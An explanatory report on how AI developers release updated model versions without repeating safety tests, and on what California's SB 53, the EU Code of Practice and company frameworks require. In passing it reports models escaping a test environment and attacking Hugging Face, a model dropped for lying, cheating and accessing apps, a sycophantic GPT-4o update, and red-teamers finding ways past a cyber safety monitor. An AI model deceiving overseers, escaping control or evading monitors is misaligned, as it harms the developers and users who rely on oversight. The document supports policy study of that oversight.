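# Releasing new versions of AI models without repeating safety tests

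## What changes in a new version and what safety testing covers

Companies often replace the AI models they offer to the public, sometimes within weeks. Before a model reaches users, its developer usually runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test the model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards. For bigger launches, the developer publishes the results in a system card, which some developers call a model card. Those results describe the version tested. A version release replaces a model in service with a changed one, and the published results and the product's name may both stay the same.

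GPT-5.5 Instant is a recent example. OpenAI made it the default model in ChatGPT on 5 May 2026, and wrote in the launch announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), that hundreds of millions of people rely on its Instant model. The same day, OpenAI published test scores in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, for instance, 87.8% of the model's responses stayed within OpenAI's policy. On 28 May, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the model to make its answers read more naturally and use fewer bullet points. The model kept its name, and on 20 June the system card still had no entry for the change. Engadget, in *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*, reported a later update that helped the model carry context across a conversation. On 6 August, OpenAI published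 scores for a "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update" in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), as the baseline for the model that was about to replace it.

For ten weeks, the model's card described a version that ChatGPT no longer used. OpenAI presented the May change as one of style. Such a change may well not affect how a model handles self-harm, but that can't be confirmed from the 5 May scores.

### Three layers of change

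New weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are only one way a deployed system can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of undisclosed changes, sorts the possibilities into three layers: the model, the system around it and the surface through which people reach it.

At the model layer, developers change the weights through further post-training, which follows the first large training run and shapes how a model behaves. They can also compress the weights, for example by storing each number with less precision. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant after training it to recognise signs of distress more accurately. Such updates usually combine several changes. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combines them into one model.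 Adjustments that look harmless alone can interact, so the combined model needs its own tests.

The system layer is everything that shapes an answer other than the weights: the system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation), classifiers that block certain requests, tools, the routing of questions between models, and the computing budget for each answer. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings. It also accidentally reduced a third setting, Extended, and restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. Classifiers can make a larger difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two products with the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request.

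Differences at the surface layer arise when one name refers to different models depending on where a person uses it. Since 6 August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" has referred to two models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced an updated version for ordinary chats only, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's coding product, kept the July version. Because they share a name, OpenAI distinguishes them in the system card by month of release.

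The layers matter because a safety score usually measures only one of them. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards. In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on sexual content, and OpenAI pointed to an extra filter that keeps graphic material from users. If OpenAI weakened that filter, users would notice, but the published score would not change.

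### Snapshots and aliases

Software developers who call a model through an application programming interface (API) can often choose between a snapshot and an alias. A snapshot is one fixed copy of the model with its own name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the company providing the model can point to a different snapshot over time. OpenAI's *chat-latest* documentation recommends snapshots to customers who want consistent behaviour, but the only version it lists for chat-latest, the alias that tracks the model in ChatGPT, is chat-latest itself. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company repointed this alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A program that called chat-latest from early June to the end of November therefore ran on at least five versions with no change to its code. Abraham and Bucknall found that deepseek-chat, an alias from the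 Chinese developer DeepSeek, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Published tests do not always name the snapshot tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", and Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from the card which dated snapshot produced those results. A dated name fixes the weights, but the provider may still change a classifier or the system prompt around them, and evaluators have only the provider's word that the model name returned with each API response is accurate. Stronger proof is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files themselves, so an evaluator can later check that the model is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested.

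### The checks before a release

OpenAI described its sequence of checks in May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It did not say how long each step takes, so most of the timings that follow are estimates based on the kind of work involved.

The developer starts with offline evaluations, running the new model on stored questions about mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and scoring its answers. These evaluations reveal a loss of ability, probably within hours or a few days, since the work is mostly computing. They don't measure behaviours that nobody has written questions for.

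Hands-on testing by experts covers some of that gap. In what they call "vibe checks", OpenAI's staff talk to the model at length, looking for behaviour that feels wrong. This could plausibly take several days. The checks produce a qualitative judgment, which a company can easily discount when the quantitative results look good.

OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch, and it promised to change this. Automated safety tests take hours or days, and longer when a poor result calls for a second round. After GPT-5.5 Instant regressed on biological safety tests, for example, OpenAI repeated them with its automated monitors switched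 on.

When OpenAI calls two models "comparable" in a system card, it can mean that the test had too little data to show a difference. For disallowed content, OpenAI gives the old and new models the same prompts and applies an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts on which the two models received different verdicts. If the models were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to be the model that failed each of these prompts. It would then be unremarkable for the new model to fail eight prompts that the old one passed and pass two that the old one failed (a two-sided probability of about 0.11). With sixteen and four, the ratio is the same, but the result would be hard to attribute to chance (about 0.01). In the May card, the share of acceptable responses on hate and harassment fell from 0.904 to 0.827, and OpenAI classed the models as comparable. A smaller fall on sexual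 content, from 0.857 to 0.806, counted as statistically significant.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI runs them only on models that may be at the frontier of ability. GPT-5.5 Instant answered 350 questions on laboratory work with viruses and attacked thirteen simulated computer networks, with up to sixteen attempts at each. It succeeded at least once on ten of the networks. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests with more reasoning effort than the product uses, to get close to the model's maximum ability. It still treats such results as a lower bound because better prompting or extra training might improve them. Building these tests is slow; for one set of laboratory questions, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to provide a human comparison. But repeating a finished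 test on a new version should take days.

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the model or its safeguards fail. It can find attacks that no stored test contains, and it takes the longest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses and hardening the system, one of the few durations the company has published. OpenAI applies red teaming to frontier models and to risky new product surfaces, so a routine update of a chat model may go without it. Some of the work carries over to later versions because OpenAI turns attacks from its internal exercises into automated tests.

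The A/B test comes last. The company gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Collecting enough ratings probably takes days to a couple of weeks. Because the test measures what people like, it can miss harmful behaviour that users like.

Monitoring continues after release and sometimes finds problems that earlier checks missed. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a snapshot of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of responses. It withdrew the snapshot less than a week later because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

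### Four situations behind a missing test report

When a new version has no test report of its own, four different things may have happened.

The developer may not have tested a change before releasing it. The accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended setting is a fairly clear example, because a company cannot test a change in advance if it does not know it is making one.

A developer may also test a new version but publish the results late or never. OpenAI deployed its distress update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and published the measurements 24 days later, on 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

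Sometimes the developer relies on tests of a related version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights but uses more computing for each answer. Such inferences are more reliable from a stronger model to a weaker one. If a stronger model falls short of a danger threshold, a weaker related model very likely does too, and OpenAI reasoned this way when it skipped tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.5 Instant. Inferring Pro's results from GPT-5.5's is riskier because Pro is the stronger configuration, and OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing could matter. For behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, the inference is unsafe in either direction, since a less capable model can also be more compliant.

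Finally, a version may pass a full set of tests and still have a problem that none of them covered. For example, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

Outsiders can often tell when a developer has relied on tests of a related version, because the developer has to cite that version's results. They find out that tests covered the wrong things once the harm becomes known. But they cannot distinguish a version that nobody tested from one whose results were not published, because in both cases the model behaves differently and there is no report. Researchers can run their own tests, but these show how the model behaves now, not what the developer knew on the day of release. Once an alias points to a newer version, researchers may not be able to reach the earlier one at all. When Abraham and Bucknall compiled their Silent Updates Scorecard,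 they found no provider that lets an outsider match an API response to the tests of the exact version that produced it.

OpenAI does test updated versions at some point, since later cards note that comparison scores for older models come from "the latest versions of those models". The scores for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant could come from tests run before its release or from tests run in August as a baseline. Even a detailed card can leave doubt about which tests OpenAI ran. The one for GPT-5.5 Instant states in one place that "evaluations of final checkpoints" put the model below the self-improvement threshold, and in another that OpenAI did not run the self-improvement capability tests. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to another kind of test.

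OpenAI has recently narrowed this gap. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such notices, reports that on 29 October 2026 the company made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card addendum for GPT-6 Luna with the same date, so outsiders have a document to examine for an update like that.

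### The pace of releases in 2026

Between 5 May and 24 November 2026 OpenAI changed its general-purpose language models at least thirteen times, leaving aside voice, image and specialist models.

| Date (2026) | Change | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes ChatGPT's default | New |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant gets a new response style | Kept |
| 24 June | chat-latest points to a new version | Kept |
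| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | New |
| 6 August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, in chat only | Kept |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | New |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | New |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | New |
| 7 October | chat-latest points to a new version | Kept |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | New |
| 29 October | GPT-6 in ChatGPT becomes less flattering on some plans | Kept |
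| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | New |
| 24 November | chat-latest points to a new version | Kept |

That is an average of one change every 17 days, and in six of the thirteen the name stayed the same. The count does not include smaller technical changes. On 25 September, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their own evaluations.

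Anthropic has also replaced models quickly. It launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to its *Release notes*. It has since labelled Fable 5, a model with knowledge up to January 2026, as "Legacy" in its *Claude Fable 5* documentation, which lists Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as current models.

Teams can test several models at once, so the interval between two releases doesn't show how long the developer tested the later one. Developers that release quickly can still reject a model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI dropped a model planned for October after internal tests. But checks that depend on people are hard to repeat in full every 17 days, which gives developers a practical reason to reuse earlier results. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol, less than the weeks of attack testing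 that OpenAI described before the GPT-5.6 preview.

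## What laws and company frameworks require when a version changes

Neither California nor the European Union makes developers repeat every safety test each time they change a model. Both impose duties for larger changes, described with words such as "substantially" and "materially", and the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change is large enough. In California, a developer that decides its change is large enough must publish a report. A company that follows the European Code of Practice must also redo its risk assessment before users get the new version.

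### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a frontier model remains one after any update, however small.

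A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, so a company that replaces a model only its staff use does not have to publish a report.

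The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe, in a safety framework that it writes and publishes, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change, and only one might owe a report. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions every year, but "substantially modified" is not among them.

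SB 53 also doesn't prescribe specific tests. A large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it reviews the results before deployment, and must then follow that description. A particular test is therefore compulsory only if the developer has promised to run it. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

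The required risk summaries are also narrow, covering only catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore publish a complete SB 53 report without mentioning that an updated chatbot handled conversations about self-harm worse than its predecessor.

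A large developer that breaks these rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It applies to missing reports, materially false statements about risk, and failures to follow the developer's own framework. A developer may change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

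New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Next Web reports that OpenAI backed the New York law and a similar one in Illinois, and describes both as stronger than California's.

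### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a company can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on testing.

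Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must carry out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one with model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It records the work in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

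The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and more computation for each answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A serious incident can also trigger an update, as can a better test method that casts doubt on the old results, even if the model itself has not changed.

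When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the full assessment and the revised report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The signatory must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full document up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report, but it gets no extra time for the assessment.

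In a full assessment, signatories can keep the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", which in practice lets them rely on tests of a related version. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose themselves. These might be based on time, the amount of training or a widening of access. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's technical standards for full evaluations, but a worrying result can lead to a full assessment.

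Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk they have identified.

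An appendix sets out the conditions for "similarly safe or safer". The reference model must have completed the full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the company must know it in enough detail to make the comparison. The newer model must not create a materially different route to harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk. The company must justify all this in the Model Report, so it still has to assess the model before release. The exemption mainly reduces the later requirements for outside evaluators, six-monthly reports and publication.

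The Code requires too little publication to keep people outside the AI Office well informed. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not publish one for a similarly safe model. Regulators could therefore have a careful justification for an update while researchers can see the changed model but no report on it.

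The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine providers that breach it from 2 August 2026, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Code has no penalties of its own, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 made the wording of company frameworks a legal matter, and an argument over such wording began within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's release framework at the time was the Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities by level. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that, under this framework, OpenAI does not release a model rated "high" in a risk area until it has put safeguards in place.

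GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level. It scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles and only slightly higher, 90% against 87%, on finding and exploiting weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI uses the web application test to measure consistency, which it had found lacking in GPT-5.2-Codex.

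Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceived their developers, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks.

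OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts supported this conclusion, and that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process.

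OpenAI's defence depended on how autonomously the model could act, but by the company's own account its evidence about this was thin. It had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, so it may not have tested for the ability that mattered to its defence. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged in the card that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

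Critics also rejected the claim that the text was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Under SB 53, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days if the note added a new condition, but not if it only explained what the framework already meant. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers false statements, not a failure to follow a framework.

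No official decision on the allegation followed in February. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly introduced the same safeguards. By August, OpenAI considered its original Preparedness Framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

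California then took action over the Hugging Face attack. It served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, when it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 15 November (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, an allegation similar to the one made in February. But the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53, and the case centres on experimental models that escaped during testing. It is unlikely to settle what the Preparedness Framework required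 of GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53 would have been a poor basis for a case about the attack. The Next Web reported in August that the escape had not triggered the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI wanted California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own practice (OpenAI, 2026). The new document serves as OpenAI's SB 53 framework and as the public summary of the framework the company needs under the EU Code.

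Under OpenAI's framework, covered models go through evaluations that can be run at scale before deployment, to check whether they may have reached a new level of risk. After deployment, OpenAI updates a model's Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

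That commitment covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent test for California and never uses the phrase. OpenAI could answer that the European test serves both purposes, or that it publishes a system card for most launches anyway. Even so, an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether, for example, the May change to GPT-5.5 Instant required a new transparency report.

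OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It has adopted the Code's three exceptions, but in looser words. Under one of the Code's exceptions, a company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception, though it would not qualify for the Code's.

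The exception for a forthcoming model applies when OpenAI plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. This is partly reasonable, because a report on the outgoing model would soon be out of date. But the older model may stay in service after its successor arrives, and the new release may be delayed. The pace of releases also weakens the six-month rule. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. If OpenAI keeps replacing models at that rate, few will remain among its most capable long enough for a six-month decision to be due.

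The framework is also weaker than the Code on lighter-touch evaluations. Signatories to the Code commit to running them at appropriate trigger points, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model. So the framework does not commit OpenAI to running even a short set of tests on every version release.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow the new framework too. The framework sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also covers harmful manipulation but defines no tiers for it, because OpenAI's approach to that risk is still exploratory. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6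 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published results under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit the rules. The framework leaves OpenAI some discretion, because it commits the company to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But OpenAI also says it reviews the risk tiers when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk. Either it did this for GPT-6 Astra and did not publish the results, or it skipped a step of its own process. The published documents don't show which.

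### Release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's newest rules, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), set separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its public release.

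OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge in ways that are hard to predict, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

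A safety case could suit frequent updates well. If its argument depends on a stated fact, such as that the model cannot work unsupervised for a whole day, a new version that can do so clearly invalidates the argument. A checklist of tests shows less clearly which results a change has made unreliable. The stage reviews may be less useful for updates. When OpenAI retrains a public model, the new version presumably starts in research and goes through each review again, but a change to a system prompt or a filter might never go through them.

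### Rules at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic used to have the most precise trigger for reassessing a model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, it carried out a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Since revising the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied mainly on risk reports that it publishes every three to six months. One report can cover several models, which suits a company that releases often, but a version may be in use for months before the next report.

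Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Like the EU Code, the framework leaves the company to decide what counts as material. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so it has accepted the European triggers for models it offers in the EU, regardless of its internal rules.

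Company frameworks can also change faster than laws. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these documents, and the median provider got 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from one that weakens safety commitments. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to their frameworks.

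### One update under each rule

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code updates its most capable product by giving the same base model new post-training. The new version solves 64% of a set of coding problems, up from 60%. It refuses harmful requests about as often as before, its tools and safeguards stay the same, and the product keeps its name. The previous version had a full risk assessment. In the OpenAI rows, the developer is OpenAI.

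| Rule | Does the update trigger a duty? | Testing | Publication or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's own criteria make it "substantially modified" | Whatever its framework promises | If triggered, a public report by release day |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | None yet | None yet |
| EU Code | Yes, if the gain materially undermines the earlier case for accepting the risks | Lighter tests at chosen trigger points; if triggered, a full assessment before release | If triggered, a new report to the AI Office; a public summary only where necessary |
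| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Same test as the Code, for models under the EU AI Act | Lighter tests are possible but not promised | If triggered, an updated Model Report "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI's November 2026 reviews | Probably, as the new version moves from research towards release | A review before each move | Depends on the rules above |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Only if the gain counts as material | If triggered, a further risk assessment | No separate report for this trigger |

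The developer could probably release this version in California without a new report, provided its framework set a higher bar for substantial changes. In Europe, much depends on whether the coding improvement also makes the model better at hacking. A four-point gain in ordinary programming may have no effect on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, or it may help the model write working attack code more reliably. A lighter-touch cyber test would give the developer some evidence of which is true.

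The "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies risk by risk. The updated model might easily qualify on biological weapons, since its biology capabilities have not changed. But if it scores higher on the relevant cyber benchmarks by more than a negligible margin, it does not qualify on cyber offence, and the developer cannot use that exemption to skip its six-monthly report. The developer also cannot claim that the model's capabilities have not changed. It could still skip the report if a more capable model were less than a month away.

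### Exempting small changes

The best reason to exempt small changes is that much of the repeated testing would add nothing. If an update makes answers shorter but doesn't change the model's knowledge of virology, another round of expert testing on biological weapons will probably give the same result. It would also occupy specialists who could be examining a new model. The Code reflects this reasoning by letting companies keep assessments that are still appropriate.

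Delaying an update can cause harm, because many updates fix problems. If a rule had required OpenAI to complete weeks of attack testing before its October 2025 update to how GPT-5 responds to users in distress, users would have kept the less careful version during those weeks. Requiring such tests for every update could also encourage developers to save up fixes and release them in large batches, which are harder to test because the changes can interact.

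Reusing earlier tests is sometimes easy to defend. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI commissioned 3,526 hours of attacks on a safety monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests and answers. The testers worked with earlier models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI judged that the new model was unlikely to change the results significantly. That is a reasonable inference because the monitor was the main thing under test, although OpenAI also changed the monitor's settings several times during the work. The results were still not reassuring, since testers found six ways to get past the monitor that each worked on all six sample requests they were given.

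The first argument against exemptions is that a developer often has to test a change to find out whether it is small. Even a modest gain can cross a danger threshold. A rise from 87% to 90% on one hacking test would look like an ordinary improvement, yet GPT-5.3-Codex reached all of OpenAI's cyber thresholds and its predecessor did not.

Small changes also add up. If a developer ignores any gain of less than three points on a cyber test, five updates in a row that each add two points could leave the model ten points above the last fully assessed version. Comparing each version only with the one before it would not reveal this. The Code partly prevents such drift by requiring that the reference model has had a full assessment, unless it predates the Code. Anthropic's earlier rule on six months of accumulated improvements dealt with the same problem. SB 53 has no comparable protection, because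 each developer chooses what to compare.

Another objection is that most of these triggers are designed around severe risks and gains in capability. The GPT-4o update that flattered users did not need to be better at anything dangerous to cause trouble, and such an update could count as small under a rule based only on capability. The Code does at least treat a change in a model's tendencies as a possible reason for a new assessment.

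Expert red teaming is slow, so it makes sense to repeat it only when there is a specific reason to doubt the old results. Automated tests of refusals, self-harm responses and cyber skills are quick to repeat once a developer has built them, so the time they take is a weak reason not to run them on every new set of weights. These tests would miss some problems, including any behaviour nobody had thought to test, but they would give the developer some evidence for calling a change small. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires a developer to have that evidence for every version release.

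## Release records: models that shipped with late, partial or no safety reports

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, developers in the United States published safety reports voluntarily. Several had promised governments they would, and most new flagship models came with a system card. In 2025 some important models were released without one, and critics accused the companies of breaking their promises. Dated documents are good evidence of what the public could read on a given day, but much weaker evidence of which tests a company had run by then.

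### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, calling it an "experimental" model. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three commitments that the company appeared to have broken:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google promised a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests of dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them.
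- In October 2023 it accepted a G7 code of conduct that called for public reporting on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems.
- In Seoul in May 2024 it promised transparency about its risk assessments, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets. It also agreed to explain how outsiders, such as governments, took part in them.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the company had already tested the model and would publish a model card when it left the experimental stage, according to TIME. That is a fair reason to wait during a small trial, when the company might change the model again within weeks, but a poor one once hundreds of millions of people can use it.

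Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists dangerous-capability tests among the work Google did before release, but gives no results from them. It gives results for five automated checks of content safety and tone. On text requests, for example, the model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Google had released the Gemini 2.0 series in between, so readers could not tell whether the new model was safer than its immediate predecessor.

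Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing and still had not finished. He said Google might instead have a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Google called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

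Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April. The model had not reached any of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But it had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

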